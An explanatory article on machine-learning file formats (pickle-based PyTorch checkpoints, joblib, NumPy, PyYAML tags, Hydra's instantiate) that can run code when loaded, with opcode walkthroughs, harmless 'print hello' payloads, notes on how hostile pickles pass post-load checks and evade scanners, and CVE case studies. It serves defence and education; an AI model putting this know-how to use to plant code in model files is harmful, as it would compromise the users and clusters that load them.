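# Model checkpoint and configuration formats that execute code when loaded

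## What does it mean for a model file to run code when it is loaded?

A trained machine-learning model consists of a large collection of numbers, adjusted during training, and program code that combines those numbers with an input to produce an output. People save the numbers to files so that they can restart a training run, publish a model, or use it on another machine. Several of the most common file formats can store more than data: the person who makes the file can choose functions that will run on any machine that opens it, before the model has computed anything. This is called load-time code execution.

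A checkpoint is the file, or set of files, that stores a model's weights. In PyTorch, a widely used Python framework for neural networks, the core of a checkpoint is a state dict, a table that maps parameter names to arrays of numbers. Inkawhich (2018), in *Saving and Loading Models*, prints the state dict of a small image classifier. It has ten entries, from `conv1.weight`, an array of 6 × 3 × 5 × 5 numbers, to `fc3.bias`, a list of ten, and holds 62,006 numbers in total. A large language model's state dict has the same form but holds billions of numbers. A checkpoint for resuming training also holds the state of the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the weights, which keeps running quantities of its own), the epoch reached and the latest loss. Inkawhich estimates that such a checkpoint is two to three times the size of the model alone.

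A checkpoint usually comes with a configuration file, a YAML or JSON text file that gives the settings for building or running the model. Hugging Face's *Loading models*, a guide to the company's Transformers library, lists the number of hidden layers, the vocabulary size and the activation function among these settings. People publish these files on model hubs, sites where others can download them. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Hugging Face Hub has over 2.1 million models. Each model has a Git repository, a folder with a version history, which holds weights, settings and sometimes Python source. A single line of Python downloads and loads a model, so a user may never look at the files.

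### Saving an object and rebuilding it

While a program runs, its model is a set of linked objects in memory. To save the model, the program converts those objects into a sequence of bytes. To load it, a program reads the bytes and builds equivalent objects.

JSON can represent text, numbers, lists and a few other built-in types, but by default not types that a programmer has defined. Pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, can represent almost anything, partly because it doesn't save the code that objects depend on. According to Python's *pickle* documentation, a saved object contains its data and the full name of its class, but not the class's code. Batchelder points out in *Pickle's nine flaws* that this misleads people, because a pickle can look as if it contains functions when it contains only their names. Pickle omits the code deliberately, so that after a programmer fixes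 a bug in a class, older files load with the fixed version.

A loader has to find whatever class or function the file specifies. Then it usually has to call something, since that is how Python makes objects.

Separately, formats differ in how much of the model they hold. A weights-only format stores arrays of numbers, so the user must first build an untrained model from code on the machine, then copy the saved numbers into it. With a whole-model format, one call rebuilds both the weights and the model's structure. PyTorch users can save either way. Inkawhich recommends the weights-only option, called a state dict, because a pickle of the whole model depends on the exact classes and directory layout at the time of saving, and can break when someone reorganises the project. Digregorio and colleagues sorted the formats of five frameworks into these two kinds, which they call "non-self-contained"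 and "self-contained". In TensorFlow, for instance, training checkpoints hold only weights, while the SavedModel format also holds the computation.

Whether a model file is safe to load does not depend simply on whether it holds only weights or a whole model. PyTorch's `torch.save` uses pickle even for a state dict, so a file that should contain only weights can also contain instructions to call functions. An ordinary unpickler, the part of Python that carries out a pickle's instructions, will follow them. (PyTorch's `weights_only=True` is a loader setting that selects a restricted unpickler, which calls only the Python functions and classes on a fixed list.) Digregorio and colleagues consider arbitrary code execution unlikely with ONNX, a whole-model format, because it describes a model as a graph of predefined operations. They also caution that a format that holds only numbers still needs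 the model's code from elsewhere, and that a user who copies that code from an unknown source faces the same risk.

### How a name in a file becomes a running function

In Python a function is an object like any other. A program can put it in a list, pass it to another function, or look it up by name while running. The lookup takes two steps, and a third line makes the call:

```python
module = importlib.import_module("builtins")
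function = getattr(module, "print")
function("hello")
```

The first line finds a module (a file or package of Python code) by name. The second gets an object from that module by name, and the third calls it. Everything in quotation marks is plain text that could come from a file, in which case the file's author decides what the program does next.

Programmers write loaders like this so that one training script can work with, say, twenty optimizers, and the configuration file names the one to use. Hydra, a Python library for managing configuration files, finds callables by the same combination of import and `getattr`. NVIDIA's Megatron Bridge library does too, in its module *bridge.utils.instantiate_utils*, which locates an object by its dotted path, "importing as necessary". The unpickler also has a method for this, which by default imports any class or function that the pickle names.

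The first time a program imports a Python module, the interpreter runs the module's code to define its functions and classes, according to *The import system* in Python's language reference. A loader that imports someone else's source file therefore runs that code even if it never calls a function from it.

Once running, the function has all the rights of the process that loaded the file. Operating systems grant permissions to processes and user accounts, and within the process Python does not restrict a function named by a checkpoint any more than it restricts the training script. If the training job can read the organisation's other model weights, use access tokens in its environment, or connect to other nodes of the cluster, so can the function. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists what researchers have found in malicious pickles on the Hugging Face Hub, including code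 that collects system details, code that steals credentials, and reverse shells, which open a connection from the victim's machine through which an outsider can type commands.

In the threat model of Digregorio and colleagues, the attacker has no prior access to the machine and cannot change its settings or the loader's options. The attacker can only make a file and get someone to load it, by publishing it on a hub or sending it directly. The target is the host system, so the model itself may work perfectly, in which case testing its answers would not reveal the attack.

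### Three routes

Files reach a running function in three ways.

| Route | Example | What happens on loading |
|---|---|---|
| A program in the file | A PyTorch checkpoint in pickle format | The unpickler carries out the file's instructions, which can include calls to functions |
| A function name in the file | A YAML file with the line `_target_: my_app.Optimizer` | Hydra imports `my_app`, finds `Optimizer` and calls it with the neighbouring settings as arguments |
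| A pointer to source code elsewhere | A model repository with its own Python modeling file, which the user loads with `trust_remote_code=True` | The Transformers library downloads the Python file and imports it |

Pickle also refers to functions by name, so the first two routes overlap. But a pickle file contains a sequence of steps, and one step can use the result of another. A Hydra file only describes objects and their arguments. Reading its text calls none of the functions it names; the calls begin when an application passes the description to Hydra's `instantiate` function. A JSON or YAML file can therefore be "just text" and still lead to code execution, depending on what the program does with the text after reading it. Python's documentation states only that loading untrusted JSON does not "in itself" create a code-execution vulnerability.

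A pickle or a Hydra file can directly name only code that the loading machine can import. That still allows it to run operating-system commands, because Python's standard library contains functions that do so. The pickle documentation includes a one-line pickle that uses such a function to print "hello world". Remote code, meaning Python source in a model repository that a library downloads and imports while loading the model, has no such limit, since its author can write whatever functions they like.

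The routes also differ in whether the user must opt in before code runs. In Transformers, `trust_remote_code` is off by default, and Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* advises turning it on only for repositories that the user trusts and whose code they have read. Neither Python's plain `pickle.load` nor `instantiate` in Hydra 1.3 has an equivalent switch, though Hydra's developers warn people to use `instantiate` only with trusted configurations.

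### When a cluster opens these files

Training clusters load model files all the time, not just when someone downloads a stranger's model. A job that has crashed or run out of its allotted time resumes by loading its latest checkpoint, which includes the optimizer state as well as the weights. Fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on new data, starts from a checkpoint that often comes from outside the organisation. Evaluation scripts load checkpoints to test them, sometimes a series from one run. When a model is served, meaning used to answer users' requests, each new copy of the server loads the files as it starts.

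Converting a checkpoint to a safer format can also run code. The conversion tool has to read the original file first, so a team converting its pickles may well unpickle each of them. Kellas and colleagues note that repositories commonly keep the original pickle beside the converted copy to support older software, so someone can still load it.

Fine-tuning a model from a hub means trusting its publisher, while resuming a job from shared storage means trusting everyone who can write to that storage, including through any other job that runs under the same account. Hugging Face's guide mentions, as a memory problem, that each process in distributed training loads the pretrained model. If a job works this way and the file contains a call, the call runs once in every process, on every node the job uses.

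### Lists, flaw numbers and integrity policies

Defences against load-time code execution mostly rely on a denylist of what a program blocks or an allowlist of the only things it permits. Hydra 1.3.4 blocks some dangerous functions by default, but its developers say this denylist "is not a complete security boundary". The release candidate of version 1.4 lets an application supply an allowlist instead, such as `my_app.*` for everything in the application's own package.

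A denylist misses any dangerous function that its developers did not anticipate, as well as any permitted function that indirectly calls a forbidden one. An allowlist rejects harmless files that need an unlisted function, and people under pressure to get a model working then turn the check off. Kellas and colleagues found both problems with pickle files, where scanners use denylists and PyTorch's restricted unpickler uses an allowlist.

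When someone finds a hole in a defence of this kind, it usually gets a CVE number. The CVE Program's *Terminology* defines a CVE ID as a unique identifier for one specific vulnerability. For example, CVE-2025-1550 refers to a flaw in the Keras framework that let a model's JSON configuration name Python functions from outside Keras, which the loader would then call. CVE numbers are a poor guide to how dangerous a format is, because they are assigned to flaws, and pickle's ability to call functions is part of its design. The warning "Only unpickle data you trust" appears at the top of pickle's manual instead.

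An integrity policy works at a lower level, in the operating system. Its rules determine which files the system records, checks or refuses before use. In the Linux kernel's policy format (2008), each rule pairs an action, such as "measure" or "appraise", with conditions that select the files. Both actions depend on a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's bytes that changes if the bytes change.

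Measurement means recording a file's hash before use, so that a verifier on another machine can check it later against a reference value, the known good hash. On Linux the kernel keeps these hashes in a log, and a security chip signs a summary of the log so that changes to it can be detected. *IMA and EVM Concepts*, a page in the documentation for the kernel's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), defines appraisal as a check on the machine itself, in which the kernel denies access to a file if its signature or hash is not the expected one. *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), an internet document on how one machine proves its state to another, instead uses "appraisal" for the remote verifier's assessment of the evidence.

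Either check establishes that the bytes are the expected ones. A pickle checkpoint that matches its reference hash contains the same instructions as when someone recorded that hash, and the unpickler still runs them on every load.

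## How does a pickle checkpoint run code?

The unpickler is a small virtual machine with its own instruction set. Pickle has no official specification, so Python's own implementations define it (Applegate and Kellas, 2026, *PICKLEFUZZER*). The fullest description of the machine is in the comments of `pickletools`, a standard-library module that prints a pickle's instructions without executing them.

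The unpickler carries out each instruction, or opcode, once and in order until it reaches STOP. There are no loops, conditions or arithmetic. It keeps the objects it is working on in a stack, where instructions add and remove objects at the top. It also has a memo, a numbered table of objects that later instructions can fetch. If a list contained the same object twice, the memo lets the unpickler restore one shared object instead of two copies.

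Pickle has dedicated instructions for plain data such as numbers, text, lists and dictionaries. The pair `(1, 2)`, for example, takes 18 bytes. One instruction pushes 1 onto a stack, the next pushes 2, TUPLE2 replaces both with a tuple, and STOP returns the tuple to the program. To rebuild a tensor (PyTorch's array of numbers), an optimizer or an instance of a user-written class, the unpickler has to find Python code and call it.

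### Instructions that import, call and alter

Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DITTO*, sort the instructions that matter for security into those that import something, those that invoke it and those that alter an object. The main ones are:

| Group | Instruction | Takes from the stack | What the unpickler does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Import | GLOBAL | Nothing; the names follow in the file | Imports the module if necessary and pushes the named function or class |
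| Import | STACK_GLOBAL | A module name and an object name | The same |
| Call or construct | REDUCE | A callable and a tuple of arguments | Calls the callable and pushes the result |
| Call or construct | NEWOBJ | A class and a tuple of arguments | Calls the class's `__new__` method and pushes the new object |
| Call or construct | BUILD | An object and its saved state | Passes the state to the object's `__setstate__` method, or copies it into the object's attributes if there is no such method |
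| Alter | APPEND | A list and an item | Adds the item to the list |
| Alter | SETITEM | A dictionary, a key and a value | Stores the value under the key |

REDUCE is the most powerful opcode because it can call any callable with any arguments. The pickle format has no loops or conditions, but this hardly limits a pickle's author, since the function that REDUCE calls can contain both. NEWOBJ is narrower. It creates an instance of a class without calling `__init__`, the method that normally sets up a new object.

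BUILD can also run code, though less obviously, by calling an object's `__setstate__` method. Python's pickle manual gives the example of a class that reads a text file line by line. An open file can't be pickled, so the class saves the file's name and the current line number, and `__setstate__` reopens the file and reads forward to that line. The class itself is harmless, but whoever writes the pickle chooses which file it opens.

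APPEND and SETITEM only handle data when they add items to ordinary lists and dictionaries, but they also work on other classes, where the unpickler calls the class's own methods for adding items. GLOBAL pushes the running program's own object, not a copy. Qin and colleagues therefore count alteration as a risk in itself, because a pickle can import an existing object and change it, which affects whatever uses that object afterwards.

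Python's developers can't easily retire any of these instructions because they promise that old pickles will stay readable. New versions of the format add opcodes but never remove or redefine existing ones. `torch.save` writes version 2 by default, which dates from Python 2.3, although the format is now at version 5. A PyTorch checkpoint therefore normally contains the older GLOBAL opcode, while files from newer Python programs contain STACK_GLOBAL.

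### A pickle that prints "hello"

The table below traces a complete pickle that calls `print("hello")`, showing the stack with its top on the right. It leaves out three bookkeeping instructions: PROTO gives the format version, FRAME marks a block that the unpickler may load in a single read, and MEMOIZE copies the top of the stack into the memo.

| Step | Instruction | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
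| 1 | SHORT_BINUNICODE `'builtins'` | `'builtins'` |
| 2 | SHORT_BINUNICODE `'print'` | `'builtins'`, `'print'` |
| 3 | STACK_GLOBAL | the function `print` |
| 4 | SHORT_BINUNICODE `'hello'` | the function `print`, `'hello'` |
| 5 | TUPLE1 | the function `print`, `('hello',)` |
| 6 | REDUCE | `None` |
| 7 | STOP | empty |

SHORT_BINUNICODE pushes a string onto the stack. After step 2 the stack holds only two strings. At step 3 the unpickler passes them to its `find_class` method, which can find functions as well as classes. The method imports the module `builtins` and returns its `print` function. TUPLE1 wraps the string "hello" in a tuple because REDUCE requires one for the function's arguments. At step 6 REDUCE calls `print`, which displays "hello" on the screen. `print` returns `None`, Python's empty value, so the unpickler pushes `None` onto the stack, and STOP returns it to the program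 as the loaded object.

In an older pickle a single GLOBAL instruction does the work of steps 1 to 3.

### How `__reduce__` writes the call

Nobody needs to write these instructions by hand. When Python pickles an object, it asks the object's `__reduce__` method how to rebuild it. The method returns a callable and a tuple of arguments, and Python writes them to the file, followed by REDUCE. This short program produces the pickle traced above:

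```python
import pickle

class Greeting:
    def __reduce__(self):
        return (print, ("hello",))

data = pickle.dumps(Greeting())
pickle.loads(data)
```

Python runs `__reduce__` on the author's machine when it saves the object. The file contains `builtins`, `print` and `hello`, but not the class `Greeting` or its name, so the last line would also work on a machine without the class.

The method may return up to six items, most of which correspond to the instructions above. The first two become a REDUCE instruction. The third is the object's state, which BUILD restores. The unpickler adds the fourth and fifth to the object as list items and dictionary entries. The sixth, supported since Python 3.8, is another callable, used for custom state restoration.

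Pickle needs to call functions during loading because many legitimate objects can't be rebuilt from their Python attributes alone. By default, the unpickler creates an empty object and copies the saved attributes into it. That works for simple classes, but a tensor keeps its numbers in a block of memory outside its Python attributes, and some saved objects must load as the same object that the library already uses. For example, PyTorch has an object for each way of laying out a tensor in memory. According to the PyTorch 2.6 source code that Debian distributes, the library saves a layout object as a call to its own function `_get_layout`, with the layout's name as the argument, and the function looks up the existing object.

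A pickle of plain data can contain a function call because it uses an old version of the format. Versions 0 to 2 have no instruction for a Python bytes object (a sequence of raw bytes), so Python saves the bytes `abc` as text, together with a call to a function that encodes the text as bytes. The comments in `pickletools` show a small list of plain data whose pickle includes a GLOBAL and a REDUCE instruction.

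A REDUCE in a checkpoint is not in itself a sign of an attack. The image classifier whose state dict has ten entries needs at least ten calls to PyTorch's function for rebuilding tensors, plus one to create the dictionary that holds them. To detect an attack, a person or a scanner (a program that searches model files for signs of attack) has to judge which functions the pickle calls and how it uses them. Python's manual advises programmers to avoid writing `__reduce__` themselves where they can, but the reason it gives is that doing so is error-prone, and it notes that some classes have no alternative.

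### Inside a `.pt` file

People usually give PyTorch checkpoints the extension `.pt` or `.pth`. Since version 1.6, `torch.save` has by default written an uncompressed zip archive, whose layout PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* (2026) sets out:

```text
checkpoint.pth
├── data.pkl
├── byteorder
├── data/
│   ├── 0
│   ├── 1
│   └── ...
└── version
```

The pickle, `data.pkl`, describes the saved object. Each file in `data/` holds the raw numbers of one storage, the block of memory behind one or more tensors. `byteorder` records whether the machine that saved the file stores the low or high byte of a number first, and `version` holds a format number.

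Pickle has a facility for referring to data outside the pickle itself. Instead of an object, the saving program writes a persistent ID, a label whose meaning the application defines, and when the unpickler meets the label it calls a method named `persistent_load`, which the application supplies. PyTorch uses this for every storage. The first array in the image classifier, `conv1.weight`, has 450 numbers. If it was on the main processor when someone saved it, its label is:

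```python
("storage", torch.FloatStorage, "0", "cpu", 450)
```

To load the tensor, the unpickler builds this tuple on the stack and passes it to `persistent_load`. PyTorch multiplies 450 numbers by four bytes each, reads the resulting 1,800 bytes from `data/0`, and returns a storage, which the unpickler pushes onto the stack. Further instructions push the tensor's shape, its starting position within the storage and the step between neighbouring numbers in each dimension. REDUCE passes the storage and these values to the tensor-rebuilding function. Finally, the unpickler stores the tensor in the state dict under the name `conv1.weight`.

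Storing a tensor's numbers separately from its description saves space when tensors overlap. In one of PyTorch's examples, a program saves a tensor of the numbers 1 to 9 and a second tensor of every other number in the first, and the archive contains a single storage for both.

A checkpoint's function calls are in `data.pkl`, which is a tiny fraction of a large model's archive. The files in `data/` run no code when loaded. But a loader can't skip `data.pkl`, because a file such as `data/0` contains only bytes, without a name, a shape or a number type. PyTorch saves tensors on XLA devices, such as Google's TPU chips, as NumPy arrays pickled in `data.pkl` itself, and the archive may then have no `data/` directory.

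Each entry in the archive also has a checksum by default. It detects accidental damage but not tampering, because anyone who changes the pickle and saves the archive again gets a matching checksum.

PyTorch's loader overrides `find_class`, the method the unpickler uses to look up names, for compatibility rather than safety. In version 2.6, the override substitutes a stand-in for old storage classes and corrects the name of a module that has moved. It passes every other name to the underlying unpickler, which is either Python's ordinary one or, with `weights_only=True` (the default since version 2.6), PyTorch's restricted one.

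`torch.load` can still read two older layouts. One is a tar archive with members named `storages`, `tensors` and `pickle`. The other is a single file with no container, which holds a series of pickles followed by the raw numbers. The loader identifies the layout from the file's contents, so renaming a file doesn't change how it is loaded. In the tar layout, the `pickle` member isn't the only one that contains pickles, because the loader unpickles a small record for every storage and tensor before it gets to the main pickle.

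Torch, PyTorch's predecessor in the Lua language, had a file format written from scratch. PyTorch's developers chose pickle instead, knowing they would give up some control. According to an answer in the PyTorch forum thread *Is new serialization format documented?*, relying on pickle gave the project robust saving that follows Python's conventions, but it also meant "less control" and files that Lua programs couldn't read.

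### joblib, scikit-learn and NumPy

PyTorch encourages people to save a state dict. Scikit-learn, the most widely used Python library for older kinds of machine learning such as regression and decision trees, has no equivalent. A scikit-learn model stores what it has learned in the attributes of ordinary Python objects, often nested several deep. A text classifier, for example, might be a pipeline containing a dictionary of words and a forest of a hundred trees. Pickling saves all of these objects in one call, including the preprocessing steps that the model needs.

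Many of these users call `joblib.dump` and `joblib.load` instead of using pickle directly. Joblib is a Python library for caching results and running work in parallel, and its file format is a pickle stream that stores large arrays more efficiently. Joblib writes a short placeholder object and then the array's raw bytes in the same file, instead of encoding the array with the usual pickle instructions. To load the file, it uses a modified version of Python's unpickler that rebuilds each placeholder, reads the bytes that follow, and replaces the placeholder with the array. The unpickler carries out all other instructions as usual, including function calls.

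Joblib's documentation warns that `joblib.load` relies on pickle and can execute arbitrary Python code, so users should not load files from untrusted sources. Scikit-learn's guide to saving models gives a similar warning about pickle and joblib. It adds that scikit-learn does not support loading a model saved with a different version of the library.

NumPy, the array library beneath both, has its own format, `.npy`. A normal `.npy` file has a short header that gives the number type and array shape, followed by raw numbers, so loading it doesn't call any function that the file's author chose. The exception is an object array, whose elements are arbitrary Python objects that NumPy can save only by pickling them. `numpy.load` therefore has an `allow_pickle` option, which has been off by default since version 1.16.3 in 2019, and it can't load object arrays unless the option is on. Turning the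 option on also makes `numpy.load` try to unpickle any file that isn't in NumPy's format, which users may not expect.

Qin and colleagues used the `allow_pickle` setting to find out which NumPy files on Hugging Face depend on pickle, by trying to load them in the restricted mode. Checkpoints from NVIDIA's NeMo toolkit are tar archives, so they looked inside for the pickled part. A file's extension didn't reliably show whether it used pickle. The `allow_pickle` setting doesn't help with joblib files, because `joblib.load` ignores it.

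### Public warnings

Up to version 2.2, Python tried to make unpickling safer by having REDUCE reject any function that a programmer hadn't registered as safe or given an attribute named `__safe_for_unpickling__`. According to the comments in `pickletools`, one of the instructions for creating objects checked only that the attribute existed, not that it was true, and another didn't check at all. Applegate and Kellas describe the scheme as easy to bypass.

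Python 2.3, released in 2003, removed the checks. According to the comments, this ended "any pretense that it might be safe" to load pickles from untrusted parties. Nobody had done the security analysis needed to promise safety, and the developers saw no use case that would justify the effort.

Kellas and colleagues date wider publicity about the danger to 2011. The manual for Python 3.1.4, released that June, warned that pickle was "not intended to be secure against erroneous or maliciously constructed data", which could be read to mean that nobody had tested it thoroughly. The current manual says explicitly that someone can construct a pickle that executes arbitrary code. The 2011 warning covered data from an untrusted or unauthenticated source, and the current one adds data that "could have been tampered with", which could include a team's own checkpoint on shared storage.

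These warnings were for Python programmers in general, many of whom used pickle for web caches and messages between programs. Applegate and Kellas credit Sultanik and colleagues with first pointing out what pickle's popularity meant for machine learning. Sultanik's group also released fickling, a tool for inspecting and modifying pickled models. The built-in help for `torch.load` now repeats Python's warning almost word for word.

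### Why checking the loaded object comes too late

Checking a loaded object cannot prevent a pickle from running code, because the unpickler makes its calls before `torch.load` or `pickle.load` returns. A program can test whether the object is a dictionary, and PyTorch's `load_state_dict` compares the names in it with those the model expects, but these checks are only useful against mistakes. A program that loads the pickle traced above can reject the file when it finds `None` instead of a state dict, but the pickle has already printed "hello" by then.

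A hostile pickle can run code and still return an ordinary state dict with good weights. It calls a function, discards the result with pickle's POP instruction, which removes the top item of the stack, and then builds the state dict. The loaded object therefore passes every check made on it.

An error partway through unpickling stops the remaining instructions but doesn't undo the earlier ones. A check can therefore come too late, as it does in PyTorch's old layout without a container. Many file formats begin with a magic number, a fixed value that lets a program recognise the file type before doing anything else. This layout has one too, but `torch.save` wrote it as a pickle, so the loader in the source that Debian distributes unpickles the first item in the file before comparing the result with the expected number. If they differ, the loader reports "Invalid magic number; corrupt file?",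 but it has already run any instructions that were in the number's place.

A check must run before a call to prevent it, and Python's manual describes two ways to do this. The first is to sign the file. The program that saves it computes a signature with a secret key, using Python's `hmac` module, and the loading program verifies the signature before unpickling. A valid signature shows that the file came from someone with the key and hasn't been changed since, so this is more useful for a team's own checkpoints than for a stranger's. The second is to override `find_class` so that it refuses unapproved names before the function reaches the stack. The manual's example accepts five harmless built-ins, such as `range` and `set`, and rejects everything else. PyTorch's restricted unpickler works on the same principle. However, Applegate and Kellas cite work by Huang and colleagues, who found insecure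 custom unpicklers in 25% of the projects they studied.

Inspecting a pickle can also run its code. The command `python -m pickle` followed by a file name loads the file to display its contents, so any calls in it run. `python -m pickletools` lists the instructions without executing them, and Python's manual recommends it for untrusted files. With a `.pt` file, the user first has to extract `data.pkl` from the archive. The listing is good but imperfect evidence of what a pickle will do. Applegate and Kellas ran the same generated pickles through `pickletools` and Python's two unpicklers, one written in Python and the other in C, and found 14 differences in behaviour, four of them serious enough to let a malicious file past a scanner.

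## How does a YAML or Hydra configuration file run code?

A configuration file can lead to a function call in two ways, even though it seems safer than a pickle because anyone can read it in a text editor. A YAML parser can make the call while reading the file, if the file contains tags for Python objects and the parser accepts them. A library such as Hydra can also make the call after parsing, when the program passes it the file's contents.

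### Tags that build Python objects

Every value in a YAML file has a tag that gives its type. Most files omit the tags because the parser can infer them. For example, it matches `3` against a set of patterns and assigns the integer tag. An author can also write a tag explicitly, so `!!float "3.14"` is read as a number instead of a string.

PyYAML, a popular Python library for reading and writing YAML, adds tags of its own for Python objects. These are the ones that matter here:

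| Tag | What PyYAML produces |
|---|---|
| `!!python/name:module.name` | The named function or class itself |
| `!!python/module:package.module` | The named module |
| `!!python/object:module.Class` | An instance of the class, with the attributes listed in the file |
| `!!python/object/new:module.Class` | An instance of the class, created with arguments from the file |
| `!!python/object/apply:module.function` | The result of calling the function with arguments from the file |

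PyYAML's manual has an example from a game, in which the program defines a class called `Hero` and loads this text:

```yaml
!!python/object:__main__.Hero
name: Welthyr Syxgon
hp: 1200
sp: 0
```

The loader finds the class in the running program and returns a hero with 1,200 hit points. The last tag in the table goes further, because it can name any function:

```yaml
greeting: !!python/object/apply:builtins.print ["hello"]
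```

If the loader accepts this tag, it imports `builtins`, finds `print` and calls it with "hello". It then stores the return value, `None`, under `greeting`. The pickle traced earlier needed seven instructions for the same call.

PyYAML was designed to save any object that pickle can, so its two longest tags accept fields for arguments, state, list items and dictionary items, which largely match what an object's `__reduce__` method returns. The manual warns that `yaml.load` "is as powerful as `pickle.load`" and may call any Python function.

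### Four loaders and a changing default

A program chooses which tags to accept through the `Loader` argument of `yaml.load`, or through a shortcut such as `yaml.safe_load`. PyYAML has four loaders:

| Loader | Shortcut | What it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| `BaseLoader` | None | The most basic YAML, with every single value left as a string |
| `SafeLoader` | `safe_load` | Standard YAML tags, for numbers, text, dates, lists and the like |
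| `FullLoader` | `full_load` | Standard tags and Python's built-in data types, such as tuples; before version 5.4, also some tags for arbitrary objects |
| `UnsafeLoader` | `unsafe_load` | Every tag, including those that call functions |

A programmer can register their own class with `SafeLoader`, which will then build instances of it. They do this in the program's code, and a YAML file can't register classes.

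From PyYAML's first release in May 2006 until March 2019, a plain `yaml.load(file)` accepted every tag. In 2017 someone obtained a CVE number for this behaviour. *CVE-2017-18342 Detail*, in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, describes it as arbitrary code execution when a program uses `yaml.load()` on untrusted data. The maintainers objected that they had designed the function to work this way and had warned about it in bold type from the start. They also thought it impossible to make `load` behave like `safe_load`, because too many programs relied on the tags that `safe_load` rejects.

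Their compromise was `FullLoader`. It would load almost everything the old loader could, but the pull request that introduced it in PyYAML promised that it avoided "all known code execution paths". The dates in PyYAML's *CHANGES*, the project's release history, show how long it took to get close to that:

| Version | Date | Change | CVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1 | 13 March 2019 | `load` without a `Loader` argument gives a warning and uses the new `FullLoader` | CVE-2017-18342 |
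| 5.2 | 2 December 2019 | `FullLoader` stops accepting `python/object/apply` | CVE-2019-20477 |
| 5.3.1 | 18 March 2020 | `FullLoader` restricts what `python/object/new` can do | CVE-2020-1747 |
| 5.4 | 19 January 2021 | Tags for arbitrary Python objects work only in `UnsafeLoader` | CVE-2020-14343 |
| 6.0 | 13 October 2021 | `load` without a `Loader` argument fails | None |

Version 5.2 removed the tag that calls functions, following a bug report titled *FullLoader is not much safer than UnsafeLoader*. This did not solve the problem, because creating an object also runs code that belongs to its class. *CVE-2020-1747*, an entry in the security company Wiz's database, attributes the next flaw to how the loader finished a new object, which was to set the object's state from the file and then perform further operations on it. In July 2020, about four months after version 5.3.1 fixed that flaw,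 people found new exploits, and the maintainers advised everyone to avoid `FullLoader` and considered dropping it. NVD's *CVE-2020-14343 Detail* attributes this last flaw to an incomplete fix for the one before. Version 5.4 ended the series of flaws by giving up the original aim, so `FullLoader` no longer builds arbitrary objects.

The maintainers kept `yaml.Loader` for compatibility, as another name for `UnsafeLoader`. A programmer whose old `yaml.load(file)` fails under version 6.0 can fix the error by writing `yaml.load(file, Loader=yaml.Loader)`, but this lets the file run code again, as it could in 2006. The sample code in PyYAML's installation instructions imports a loader under the name `Loader`.

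### Hydra's `instantiate`

`yaml.safe_load` gives no protection against the second way of running code, because a Hydra file needs no special tags. It names its function in an ordinary string under an ordinary key:

```yaml
optimizer:
  _target_: my_app.Optimizer
  algo: SGD
  lr: 0.01
```

Here `algo` selects the training method, stochastic gradient descent, and `lr` sets the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. The application reads the file into `cfg` and calls `instantiate(cfg.optimizer)`. Hydra then finds the class and calls it as if the programmer had written `my_app.Optimizer(algo="SGD", lr=0.01)`.

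The key `optimizer` means something only to the application. Hydra does not check that the target is an optimizer, or even a class, so these lines work equally well:

```yaml
optimizer:
  _target_: builtins.print
  _args_: ["hello"]
```

`_args_` holds positional arguments. The application's code hasn't changed, but the call now prints "hello" and returns `None`. The training script will probably crash soon afterwards, when it tries to use `None` as an optimizer, but as with pickle, the call has already run by then.

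Configurations are often nested. A trainer may need an optimizer and a dataset, each with its own `_target_`, and by default Hydra builds these inner objects first and passes them to the outer one. A program that inspects only the outermost target misses the inner calls. Setting `_partial_: true` makes Hydra return a function with some of its arguments already filled in, which the application calls later, possibly long after loading the model.

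Hydra also lets the user override settings on the command line and configures Python's logging system from the same files. A logging configuration can name the classes that handle log messages, so it is another way to specify in text which code runs.

### NeMo, Uni2TS and FlexTok

Hydra's original users mostly wrote their own configuration files. The risk changes when a library ships the file with a downloadable model, because the user's machine then acts on a file that a stranger wrote. In January 2026 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published a study of three libraries that passed such files to `instantiate` without checking them. The libraries' developers wanted to build a few of their own classes with simple arguments, but they seem to have overlooked that `instantiate` accepts any callable.

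NeMo, NVIDIA's framework for building speech and language models, uses the extension `.nemo` for its tar archives. Each archive contains a PyTorch checkpoint and a settings file, `model_config.yaml`. A variant, `.qnemo`, instead stores the weights in safetensors, a weights-only format that contains no pickle. When a user called `restore_from()` or `from_pretrained()`, NeMo read the settings and passed them to Hydra before setting up the model. `from_pretrained()` also accepts the name of a model on Hugging Face, so a single line of Python could download an archive and run the function its author had chosen. Unit 42 believes the flaw had existed since at least 2020.

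The NeMo case also shows that a safe loader for the weights helps little if another file in the same archive is loaded without similar protection. PyTorch's restricted unpickler should have stopped a malicious pickle in the checkpoint, according to Unit 42, but the YAML file beside it never went through the unpickler.

Uni2TS is a Salesforce library for forecasting time series, such as sales or electricity demand. It loads weights only from safetensors files, which have no place for a full description of the model, so it keeps the settings in a separate `config.json`. Normally Hugging Face's `huggingface_hub` library reads plain values from this file and passes them to a class the programmer chose in advance. But it also lets a library register a "coder", a function that converts a particular argument before the class receives it. Uni2TS registered a coder that called `instantiate`, so the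 library's own code made the call even though the JSON and the weights were both plain data.

FlexTok, a library from Apple and the Swiss university EPFL that converts images into tokens for a model, could read its configuration from a safetensors file. The file's optional metadata section, `__metadata__`, can contain only strings. Model settings include lists and nested tables, so FlexTok stored them in those strings as Python notation and decoded them with `ast.literal_eval`. This standard Python function builds numbers, lists and dictionaries from text. It can't call functions, but a malicious string can make it use up memory or crash. FlexTok then passed the decoded settings to Hydra. When a user loaded a model from Hugging Face, FlexTok took the same settings from `config.json`.

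In April 2025, Palo Alto Networks told all three groups about the flaws. FlexTok's developers changed their code in June to parse the configuration as YAML and permit only listed classes, and they now warn users to load models only from sources they trust. Salesforce released a fix with an allowlist of modules on 31 July, and its flaw was later numbered CVE-2026-22584. NVIDIA fixed NeMo's flaw, CVE-2025-23304, in version 2.3.2. Both CVEs are rated High severity.

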